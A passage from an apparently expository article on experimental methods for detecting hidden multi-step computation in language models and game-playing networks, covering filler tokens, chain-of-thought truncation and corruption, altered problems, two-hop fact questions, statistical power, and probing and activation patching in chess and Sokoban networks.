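| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |

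The same filler can help a model on one task and not on another, as it did with DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5.5 was already so accurate without filler that filler could barely improve its score, so testing whether filler helps it would require harder problems. An outside tester also has to trust that a closed model's provider has switched off the model's reasoning.

The largest reported gain, from 61.7 to 91.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is among the least certain. Anthropic's interface does not let users write the start of this model's reply, so the model had to produce the filler itself. Baherwani and colleagues warn that selection may affect such results, because the attempts compared may not be typical. Judging by the margin of error they give, the 91.7 per cent figure is based on only about 80 answers.

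In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested models on arithmetic problems in which each step depends on the one before. For example, given ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, the model has to find 3da − 79, which takes four operations, with results 102, 81, 243 and 164. Filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 from 31 to 61 per cent, and that of Kimi K2, another open-weight model, from 18 to 36 per cent.

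A gain this large on a serial task doesn't show that filler adds steps, because four operations fit easily into the roughly 60 layers of these models. Brauer and colleagues read the activations of DeepSeek V3 and found that the intermediate values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers with and without filler. Filler spread this single-pass computation over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. They caution that this is a visual comparison on one task. Still, the order of the values across layers is better evidence about whether filler adds steps than the gain in accuracy is.

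### Controls for the prompt and the problems

Filler can change a model's behaviour without giving it useful room to compute. When Baherwani and colleagues used lists of animals or fruits as filler, Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy fell from about 90 per cent to nearly zero, because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote long replies. With Qwen3-235B, the fillers that did the most harm in prompts without solved examples gave the best results in prompts with five or ten solved examples. Experimenters should therefore keep the solved examples identical across conditions except for the filler, and count badly formatted replies separately from wrong answers.

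Placing the filler before the question is a useful control because it keeps the text's content and length the same, but computation at the filler positions can't use the question that follows. Brauer and colleagues found no gain from filler placed there. In a related control on Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler from attending to any earlier text. On multiplication without solved examples, the gain remained, so in that setting it can't have come from computation on the particular problem.

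Trying many kinds of filler makes it more likely that a gain is due to chance. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), the best type and amount of filler for multiple-choice questions differed between models, with gains of up to 12.4 percentage points. Suppose 17 fillers have no effect, and each is tested on a different set of 1,000 problems. If the true accuracy is 50 per cent, the highest of the 17 scores will still average nearly 53 per cent. Choosing the filler on one set of problems and measuring its effect on another avoids this error.

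A gain can also come from a shortcut that the experimenter overlooked. Baherwani and colleagues told models to reply "N/A" instead of giving the product whenever the product was odd. With filler, Opus 4.5 did this for 44.5 per cent of odd products, up from 33.5 per cent, and its accuracy on the other products did not fall. A model can do this by checking only the last digits of the two factors, because a product is odd exactly when both factors are odd, though the paper describes it as computing a property of an answer that the model has not yet produced. Filler raised Qwen3-235B's rate from 0 to 98.8 per cent, but its accuracy on the other products fell substantially, and a model that always replied "N/A" would score 100 per cent on this measure.

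Another weakness of competition problems is that a model may have seen them, or close variants, in training, so a correct immediate answer may come partly from memory. Freshly generated problems prevent a model from recalling whole problems, but they tend to be more uniform and so easier to solve with a shortcut.

### What a figure in human minutes means

A figure such as 3.5 minutes usually comes from fitting a curve to success rates on problems of different lengths, for example

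$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where t is the time a person would need, h is the time at which the model succeeds half the time, and β determines how quickly success falls off. With h = 3.5 minutes and β = 1, the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on problems that take a person 52 seconds.

In Greenblatt's measurement, a language model estimated the human times. If its estimates were all half the true values, the correct figure would be 7 minutes. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which measured models against the five fastest human solvers of each problem, notes that its horizons are sensitive to the human times it used. Such an error matters less in a comparison between immediate answers and answers given after filler, because it affects both equally.

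The time a person takes on a task is also a poor measure of how many dependent steps it requires. A person may spend three minutes on a long sum whose parts a network can handle in parallel, or on deriving a result that the network has memorised.

### How many problems the comparison needs

Suppose the true accuracies are 45 and 51 per cent, and each condition uses its own random sample of problems. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, an experiment with 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, needs

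$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} \approx 7.85 \times \frac{0.4974}{0.0036} \approx 1{,}080$$

problems per condition. Halving the difference to 3 points would take about four times as many. To detect a 6-point gain separately at each of four levels of difficulty, the experimenter needs roughly this many problems at each level.

Using the same problems in both conditions usually reduces the number, because a problem that is easy in one condition tends to be easy in the other. Let b be the share of problems that filler changes from wrong to right, and c the share that it changes from right to wrong. The number of problems needed is then about

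$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{(b + c) - (b - c)^2}{(b - c)^2}$$

If b is 13 per cent and c is 7 per cent, the gain is still 6 points, but about 430 problems are enough. If a model's two answers to the same problem were independent, the formula would give 1,080 again.

Brauer and colleagues used this kind of comparison on 1,500 questions that required adding two remembered facts. With DeepSeek V3, filler that consisted of counting changed 135 answers from wrong to right. Their p-value of about 0.0005 implies that roughly 85 answers changed from right to wrong, for a net gain of just over 3 percentage points. Treating the same results as two separate samples would have given a p-value of about 0.03.

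Published margins of error also need checking. Baherwani and colleagues describe theirs as 95 per cent intervals, but for a score of 45.8 per cent on 1,000 problems, their margin of 1.6 points either side is only one standard error. A 95 per cent interval would be about twice as wide. The gains for Opus 4.5 are still clear with the wider intervals, but some smaller gains and losses are not.

### Cutting short or corrupting written reasoning

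An experimenter can also let the model reason in writing, then interfere with the text and ask for the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test they cut the reasoning off after each sentence. In another they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. They also replaced the reasoning with dots, which did not improve accuracy over answering immediately.

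The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10 per cent on three sets of school science questions. Without reasoning, the model already got between 82 and 96 per cent of the science questions right, but only 28 per cent of the algebra problems. On a set of logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy only from 42 to 43 per cent.

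An unchanged answer can mean that the model could have answered straight from the question, without the steps, or that earlier steps had already produced the answer before the interference. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found examples of both by forcing two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, to answer partway through their reasoning. On general exam questions, most of which need only recall, forced answers were already accurate at the start of the reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, they started near chance and improved gradually as the reasoning went on.

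Asking for an immediate answer to the same question separates the two cases. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), Scalena, Candussio and colleagues used this control in a more detailed version of the truncation test. They excluded problems that the models solved without reasoning, then cut the reasoning on the remaining problems after every sentence. The model's confidence in an answer often jumped at a single sentence and stayed high afterwards. The jump often came after 13 to 23 per cent of the reasoning for Google's Gemma 4 and 43 to 68 per cent for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. The sentences before the jump were necessary, but those after it changed little, even when the model appeared to be checking its work.

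Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b on competition problems. When they changed 20 per cent of the numbers before the jump, the model still reached the same answer in 61 per cent of runs, against 95 per cent for changes after it. The comparison is somewhat uneven. For changes before the jump, they removed all the later text, and that text might have helped the model recover. For changes after it, the model could still read the correct earlier working.

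The position of the answer in the text can also distort a corruption test. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave a model with 3 billion parameters solutions to grade-school problems and corrupted the final third of each. Accuracy fell by 76 percentage points when the solutions ended with a line stating the answer, but by only 4 points when Garcia first removed that line. The model had mostly been copying the last line, so the large drop did not show that the last reasoning steps mattered most to its answer. This copying nearly disappeared in a model with 32 billion parameters. Garcia recommends a question-only control, a check on where the text states the answer, and corruption at every position, not just one.

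Even with these controls, an unchanged answer doesn't show that the written steps misdescribe what the model did. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a measure that counts reasoning as unfaithful if replacing all of it with three dots leaves the answer unchanged. But a model that can add five numbers internally may still use its written remainders when it has them.

A corruption test is more informative when the experimenter predicts the new answer beforehand. Adding 3, 5, 6 and 2 modulo 7 gives running totals of 3, 1, 0 and 2. If the experimenter changes the second total from 1 to 4 and lets the model continue, a model that relies on its written steps should write 3 and then 5, while one that ignores them should still answer 2. Any other answer may only mean that the altered text disrupted the model's processing.

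## Testing a model by changing the problem

An experimenter can also keep the thinking time the same and change the problem, so that a stored answer no longer fits but the procedure still works. For example, the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 2 add up to 16, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. Changing the last number to 4 makes the sum 18 and the remainder 4. A model that still answers 2 may have recalled the old problem, while one that answers 5 has made some other mistake. It helps to write down beforehand which wrong answer each explanation predicts, and to count those answers separately.

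Each change in the table controls for something that the one above it leaves open.

| Change | Example | Controls for | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers | 3, 5, 6, 4 | Lookup of the whole problem | A method that fits only this type of problem |
| New rule | 3, 5, 6, 2 modulo 5, which gives 1 | Methods tied to the old rule | Whether the new rule is harder |
| Rarer case, same work | 6, 6, 6, 6, which has an unusually high total | Extra difficulty | Which part of the work fails |
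| New combination | The remainder of one list becomes the first number of the next | Failure of a single part, if the experimenter tests each part alone | Whether the training data already linked the parts |

### New numbers and new rules

Changing the numbers is the easiest test to run. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which new numbers in grade-school word problems lowered the accuracy of common models. The new numbers have to be as easy as the old ones, though. Replacing 12 × 34 with 87 × 96 keeps the number of digits but adds carries, so even a model that actually does the multiplication could do worse.

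A more demanding test changes the rules of the problem. In base seven, for example, 45 + 36 is 114, because 5 + 6 is one seven and four units. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) compared language models on familiar tasks and on versions with changed rules. The models did substantially worse under the changed rules, with or without written reasoning, but usually better than chance. A separate check tested whether a model understood the new rule. For base seven, the check might be to give the number that follows 66, which is 100. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the changed tasks, so misunderstanding the rule explains little of its decline.

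A model can score poorly under a new rule even if it calculated, rather than recited, its answers under the old one. The addition module that Goodfire described works out sums modulo 2, 5 and 10, among others. It can add decimal numbers that never occurred together in training, but those three remainders don't give the last digit of a sum in base seven. A changed rule can therefore make a parallel shortcut fail as completely as lookup does.

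Developers have long since replaced the models scored in 2023. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer open-weight reasoning models on addition and multiplication in base 7 and base 10, with 50 problems for each combination of base, operation and number of digits. The models tried every problem 32 times. Even when accuracy on the first attempt was similar, the share of problems solved at least once could differ widely.

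Repeated attempts are useful in any changed-rule test because they can reveal differences between models that score the same on the first attempt. Suppose one model has a 50 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both score about 50 per cent on the first attempt. After 32 attempts, the first has almost certainly solved every problem at least once, while the second has still solved only half. This suggests that the first model has a general method but often makes mistakes, while the second has a method that covers only some cases.

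### Rare cases that take the same work

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, CAT becomes PNG, and with a shift of 12 it becomes OMF. The procedure is the same, but a shift of 13 is far more common on the internet. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) used pairs like this to test whether a language model's accuracy depends on how often a task or an answer occurs in ordinary text. A model that just carried out the procedure would do equally well on both tasks in a pair.

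McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy at decoding shift ciphers ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable messages to 92 per cent for the most probable. o1 did about equally well on the common and rare tasks in the original pairs, but most of its scores were too close to perfect to reveal a difference. But on a harder sorting test, in which every word began with "i", it sorted the words into alphabetical order more reliably than into reverse order.

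A model may need much more hidden reasoning for one task than for another, even when its accuracy is almost the same on both. When o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words, it was right every time. When it used the second letters, it was right 99.9 per cent of the time but needed far more tokens. Repeat tests on a current model will probably need harder cases than those used for o1, and should record the number of tokens as well as the accuracy.

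A trace from DeepSeek-R1 suggests how the probability of a text can affect a calculation. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that R1 decoded a cipher correctly but repeatedly expressed doubt about the result because it made no sense in English. In an encoding example, R1's working was right but its final answer was wrong. These are single examples, but they show that sensitivity to probable text need not come from a stored answer, since a model can follow the procedure and then express doubt about it.

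### When the altered problem is easier

Malek and colleagues collected 97 well-known puzzles and edited each one slightly so that the answer became obvious. This made the puzzles easier, so critics can't object that the new versions are harder, as they can with most altered problems.

In one of the original problems, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to determine whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because the three counts leave different remainders when divided by 3, and every meeting shifts all three remainders by the same amount, so they stay different. If the chameleons were all one colour, the other two counts would both be zero and so have the same remainder. Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15, so the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off and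 all turn maroon.

The models did well on the originals and poorly on the easy versions, often reusing steps from the harder solution. For 64 of the easy puzzles, Malek and colleagues also wrote a version with the same logic in a new setting, such as football fans who change teams. Every model did better on these than on the versions that resembled the famous puzzles. The models could handle the logic, so at least part of the failure came from memorizing the originals. The models included reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, all from 2025 or earlier.

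In other tests by the same group, accuracy fell for reasons unrelated to remembering a problem. When o1 had to count three or more different words in a passage of at least 2,000 words, its accuracy fell below 40 per cent, although it was nearly perfect on short passages. The rule was the same, but there was more to count and more text to search, and small errors add up over a long task. A drop in accuracy is evidence of memory only when a control of equal length and difficulty, without the familiar wording, doesn't show the same drop.

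### Two-hop questions

Questions that combine known facts allow a tighter control, because the experimenter can test each fact alone. The standard example is a two-hop question such as "Who is the spouse of the singer of 'Imagine'?", which combines the fact that John Lennon sang the song with the fact that he was married to Yoko Ono. The question doesn't name Lennon, so a model that works out the answer has to retrieve his name, or some internal equivalent, before it can look up his wife.

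But a model may also have learned to connect the two ends directly. Many texts about "Imagine" mention Yoko Ono, so the title alone makes her name a likely answer, and a correct immediate answer isn't evidence that the model used the middle fact. Writing a new question doesn't help if its two ends appear close together in the training data.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, removed the problem by inventing 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They used 30 wordings of each to fine-tune four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included two-hop questions, answered both with and without written steps. The models learned the other 243 pairs only as separate facts and were tested on these.

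All four models could recall the single facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues also found that the probabilities Llama and Qwen gave to the right city were no higher than when the cities were shuffled at random among the questions. So the models had not made partial progress that was too small to show in the accuracy scores.

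Immediate answers may fail because the model stores the two facts in the wrong order. A forward pass can't use a result from layer 20 to look something up in layer 10. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, the order would be right about half the time, and the model would answer correctly about as often. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the first facts into lower layers of Llama and the second facts into higher ones, but immediate answers still failed.

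The models sometimes succeeded when both facts appeared in the same training document or together in the prompt. Success with a shared training document is weak evidence of two-hop reasoning, because a document that contains both "Russ" and "Showing" can teach the direct link between them. When both facts are in the prompt, the model can attend to them at once and doesn't have to retrieve either from its weights.

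The clearest success came from combining invented facts with real ones. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama, for example, that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. No earlier text could have linked the invented name to Scala's creator. Llama recalled over 99 per cent of the new facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones, and immediately answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly. If all its correct answers came from questions where it could recall the real fact, it got nearly a third of those questions right.

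### Chains of natural facts

After measuring the effect of filler on Claude Opus 4.5, Ryan Greenblatt reported that recent models could answer some two-hop and three-hop questions about natural facts without written steps. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models with reasoning switched off to measure how this ability declines as questions require more hops. They built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, and counted a chain for a model only if the model could answer a separate question about each fact in the chain.

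Working from memory, the models combined the facts correctly in 37 to 64 per cent of two-fact chains, but in at most 12 per cent of chains with four or more facts. This decline is steeper than it would be if every extra link had the same chance of success, in which case the best model's 64 per cent would fall to 26 per cent (0.64³) for four facts. One explanation is that each lookup leaves fewer layers for the next.

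The models could recall every fact, so forgetting isn't the cause, and a general inability to combine facts isn't either. When Detkov and colleagues put the facts in the prompt under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains, the same models got all two-fact chains and at least 94 per cent of three-fact chains right. On six-fact chains, they were right 2 to 6 per cent of the time from memory and 4 to 29 per cent from the prompt. Using real names in the prompt, so that the models could draw on memory and the prompt together, raised accuracy on six-fact chains to between 36 and 71 per cent.

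Putting the facts in the prompt doesn't always make them easy to combine. In a second test, the prompt listed the links in a random network of 50 to 60 points, and the models had to name a point exactly two links from a given one. They succeeded 9 to 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 15 per cent for random guessing. This task is harder than following one chain because the models also have to exclude direct neighbours.

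Detkov and colleagues removed any chain in which two non-neighbouring members are directly linked in Wikidata. This excludes some shortcuts, but a magazine article can mention a film and its director's birthplace together even if the database doesn't connect them. Some correct answers to the two-fact questions may therefore come from remembered links. The scores come from open-weight models, and the newest closed models may manage longer chains.

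### Why natural facts combine better

Natural facts probably appear in many settings in the training data, sometimes as the second part of a longer inference, whereas an invented fact appears only in the role it was given in fine-tuning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained a small transformer on a large set of invented facts individually, and on combinations of only some of them.

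After long training, the network could answer new two-hop questions if it had practised the second fact in other combinations, even when it had learned the first fact only on its own. It always failed if it had never practised the second fact in a combination. This adds to the grokking results of Wang and colleagues by showing which of the two facts must be practised in combination. It also fits the mixed experiment with Llama, where the invented fact came first and the well-practised natural fact came second.

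The proposed reason is that a single-fact question contains the name in writing, while in a two-hop question the second lookup has to start from an internal state produced by the first. Practice with the written name doesn't train the upper layers to start from that state. This would also explain why forcing the second facts into higher layers didn't help Llama. Reusing the same layers for both lookups did help in the small transformer.

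Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, attributes the failure to the first fact instead. Shi fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on false facts, such as a new citizenship for a real person, and asked two-hop questions about the consequences, such as who leads that person's country. The models stated the new facts correctly 97 to 100 per cent of the time, but answered only about 30 per cent of the 213 two-hop questions correctly. They had answered 51 to 54 per cent correctly on the same chains with the original facts.

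Their mistakes are informative. In a quarter to a half of the errors, the models answered with the middle item itself, giving "Japan" when the question asked for a head of state. Shi concludes that fine-tuning stores "Japan" as a word to say, and not in the form that the next lookup can use. To correct this, Shi added a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2}$$

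Here h_t(d(s)) is the internal state at layer t after the model reads a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of s", where s is a person, and e_t(o) is the original model's state at that layer when it reads the new country's name in a neutral sentence. The term pulls h_t(d(s)) towards e_t(o). Another term keeps the states for descriptions of other people from changing. Accuracy rose to between 62 and 71 per cent with no two-hop questions in the training data. Interventions on the internal states also suggested that the form of the first fact mattered.

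Both explanations may be right, since each concerns a different half of the question. To tell how much each contributes, an experimenter could keep the first fact natural and teach the model a new second fact. The model should fail if the problem is unpractised second facts and succeed if it is badly stored first facts.

Shi's experiments included questions of this kind, and models trained with ordinary fine-tuning answered 81 to 89 per cent of them correctly. But the answer to each question was the word the model had just learned to say, and Shi trained a separate set of extra weights for each case, so a model could often answer correctly by repeating that word. A fair test would teach a model hundreds of second facts together, so that it had to choose between them.

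### Tracing an answer to training documents

With access to the training data, an experimenter can check whether it links the two ends of a question. A text search for documents that mention both "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" is a cheap start, though it will miss translations and other names for the same person. Influence functions can also find documents that share no words with the question. They estimate how the probability of an answer would change if a document had counted slightly more in training:

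$$I(z) = \nabla_\theta \ell(y)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z)$$

Here ℓ(y) is the model's loss on the answer y, ℓ(z) is its loss on document z, and H describes the curvature of the training loss around the final weights θ. The score is positive if learning the document better would also make the answer more probable.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used this method to compare factual questions with simple mathematical ones. The most influential documents often contained the answers to the factual questions but rarely the answers to the mathematical ones. For mathematical questions, the same documents tended to influence the model's answers to many questions of one type, even when the numbers differed, and they often demonstrated a solution method in formulas or code. We would expect this pattern if the model had learned a procedure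 from worked examples.

The pattern doesn't show how the model performs the procedure. A page that explains long addition could help a network learn to carry digits, or help it learn a parallel shortcut with the same results. The scores are also approximate, because nobody can compute H exactly for a model with billions of weights, and the search covers only a sample of the training data. If a thousand documents contain the same fact, each may have little influence, so even a remembered answer can lack an obvious source.

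### Changing the value of a goal

Animal psychologists use a test called outcome devaluation to distinguish habits from planned actions without verbal questions. A rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets unattractive, away from the lever, for example by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea. The rat then returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything. It should press less if it was pressing because it expected pellets, but it will carry on if it was pressing out of habit. Habitual pressing is more common after long training.

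The test is structured like a two-hop question. The rat has learned separately that the lever brings pellets and that pellets cause sickness, and it has to combine the two. Experimenters withhold the pellets during the test because otherwise the rat could learn from the test itself that pressing the lever leads to something unpleasant.

To test whether a trained game policy (a network that maps each position to a move) plans, an experimenter needs an input that changes a goal's value. The ChessBench student has no such input, so if it kept playing to win after someone decided that losing is better, that would not show whether it plans. A plain tree search, by contrast, starts playing to lose once a programmer reverses the scores of finished games.

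A suitable game could be a maze in which the first move, left or right, determines whether the player reaches a red or a blue gem ten moves later. The screen shows what each gem is worth.

1. Train the policy on many mazes with varying values, so that it learns to use the display. In a selected group of mazes, always make the red gem worth more.
2. Freeze the weights and set the red gem's value to zero in the selected mazes. Record only the first move, before the policy gets any further information.
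3. Repeat the test with the blue gem worth zero instead. The policy should still head for red, so a change here would mean that unusual values simply disrupt it.
4. Put both gems one step away, with red worth zero. If the policy still takes the red one, it hasn't registered the new value and the main test is uninformative.

The result is the difference

$$D = P(\text{towards red} \mid \text{blue worthless}) - P(\text{towards red} \mid \text{red worthless})$$

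If the policy heads for red in 98 per cent of the selected mazes when blue is worthless and in 95 per cent when red is worthless, D is 0.03 and the first move is mostly habit. If it heads for red in 10 per cent of the mazes when red is worthless, D is 0.88.

Even a high D doesn't require the policy to look ahead through the ten moves. It may have stored which gem each first move usually leads to, and combine this with the current values:

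$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid s,a)\, v(o)$$

where s is the position, a the move, o the gem and v(o) its value. Suppose left leads to red 90 per cent of the time and to blue otherwise, and right does the reverse. With red worth 3 and blue worth 1, left scores 2.8 and right 1.2. When red drops to zero, left scores 0.1 and right 0.9, so the policy switches sides after two multiplications and one addition per move.

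Swapping the two gems in the maze without changing their values makes those stored predictions wrong. A policy that relies on them will head towards the red gem's old location. A policy that works out the route from the maze on the screen will turn the other way, whether it follows the corridors in order or finds the connection by a parallel shortcut.

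## Looking inside the network for intermediate results

To find out whether a policy follows a maze's corridors in order or finds the route by a parallel shortcut, an experimenter has to read and then change the network's activations, which are the numbers its layers pass on.

Take the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The test has five stages.

1. Name the intermediate result that each explanation needs. With hidden steps, the model has to find Texas before it can find Austin. With lookup, it goes straight from Dallas to Austin. A parallel shortcut might collect places linked to Dallas and, separately, names of state capitals, then pick the name on both lists. Only hidden steps need Texas.
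2. Look for that result with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations from many such questions. A linear probe gives each state k the score w_k · g, where g is the list of activations and w_k a list of learned weights, and picks the state with the highest score.
3. Check the probe against a control. The cities in the test should be absent from the probe's training data, because otherwise the probe may itself have learned that Dallas is in Texas. The experimenter can also train the same probe on the raw input, or on a copy of the network with random weights.
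4. Change the result by activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another input. Here the experimenter runs the model on a text about California and copies the activations for the state into the Dallas question.
5. Compare the new answer with a prediction made beforehand. If the model uses the state, it should now answer Sacramento. If it uses lookup or the two lists, it should still answer Austin. As with altered written steps, any other answer is inconclusive.

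The text about California shouldn't mention a city. If it mentions Oakland, the patch may also transfer "Oakland", and the model would then be able to produce the predicted answer from a stored link from Oakland to Sacramento, without using the state.

A patch often weakens an answer without replacing it, so experimenters measure the drop in its log odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

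where p is the probability of the answer before the patch and p′ the probability after it. A drop of 1.5 takes a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent.

### Why a readable quantity may go unused

A probe can detect Texas in a network that doesn't use it to produce the answer. The model may recall the state as a by-product of reading any city's name and still get Austin through a direct link from the city. In that case the probe succeeds, but patching the representation of Texas doesn't change the answer.

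A probe can also pick up copies of a quantity along with the original. Suppose ten units in a layer carry the same number, but only one of them feeds into the answer. Because all ten carry the same information, the probe may weight them equally. A push along the probe's direction then moves the one unit that affects the answer only 1/√10 (about 32 per cent) as far as an equally large push on that unit alone, so the intervention looks weak even though the answer depends on the quantity.

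Patching can mislead when two units carry the same number and either is enough to produce the answer. Replacing one then changes nothing, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the number. Patching both units at once reveals the effect. The experimenter can also reveal it by doing the reverse, copying the original activation into a run that gives the wrong answer and checking whether the right answer returns.

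### A later move in Leela's chess network

In chess, a natural intermediate result is the move a player plans to make on their following turn. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this planned move in the 15-layer network that proposes moves for Leela Chess Zero, running the network without search. The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could change the activations for one square without changing the others.

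Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker version of it did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They guessed that, when choosing the knight's move, the network would use information about the rook's move stored at h4, the square where the rook will land.

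For each puzzle, the researchers generated a slightly different position, for instance by adding or removing a piece, that changed Leela's choice a lot but the weaker network's very little. Such a change should matter much more to a network that looks ahead than to one that relies on simple patterns. They then copied the activations for one square in one layer from the altered position into the original.

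In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most damaging of 61 other squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. In early layers, the important square was the one that differed between the two positions. In middle layers it was the landing square of the third move, and in late layers the landing square of the first.

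One attention head in layer 12 accounts for part of this shift. It often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's (h4 to g6 in the example). Setting that connection alone to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces, such as knights or rooks. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from passing on the consequences of the third move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles they tested.

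A probe identified the third move's destination square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for probes trained on a network with random weights.

These results support the idea that the network takes hidden steps, because its choice of first move depends on a later move it has already represented. They don't show that it plays through the moves in order. The squares of the opponent's reply were not similarly important, and the network might recognise a mating square from the arrangement of the pieces, then find the move that prepares it. Jenner and colleagues also followed only the best line in each puzzle, so they could not say whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that it considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though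 this varies greatly between positions. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the ChessBench student, which is similar in design and strength, may also look ahead.

### Right answers that later layers discard

An intermediate result can influence the output without deciding it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the same Leela network's output stage to the activations of earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. This gives the move the network would choose if its remaining layers contributed nothing. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. With Jenner and colleagues' difficulty filters, there were 8,648 such puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

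Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, the attention experiment and the probe on these positions, and found much the same pattern as in the solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. The probe identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, against 90 per cent for solved puzzles. In one position, cutting the connection in layer 12 reduced the probability of the right move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. Look-ahead was therefore raising the right move's probability, but not enough for the network to choose it.

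Most of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Late layers gave more weight to safety than earlier ones did. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations near the end of the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had lost. The change also made it fail some puzzles it had previously solved.

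Someone who knew only about the look-ahead found by probing and patching would have predicted the wrong move in all of these positions. Leela appears to combine hidden steps with a learned preference for safe moves, which sometimes overrides the look-ahead.

### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, with no explicit model of how moves change the board. The network has three layers and, unlike a standard transformer, runs them three times before each move, using the same weights each time.

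Researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Each probe's input was only the 32 activations at one square in one layer. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board, so the network had already done most of the computation needed to predict its own moves.

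The researchers then made the player stand still for the first five steps of a level, which gave the network 15 extra internal passes. Over those passes, the probes predicted more accurately what the network would later do. Some plans started from a box and grew towards a target, while others grew backwards from a target. The network also abandoned routes that turned out to be blocked.

For the causal test, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, and the results for random vectors of similar size.

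| Layer changed | Player's route, probe weights | Player's route, random | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

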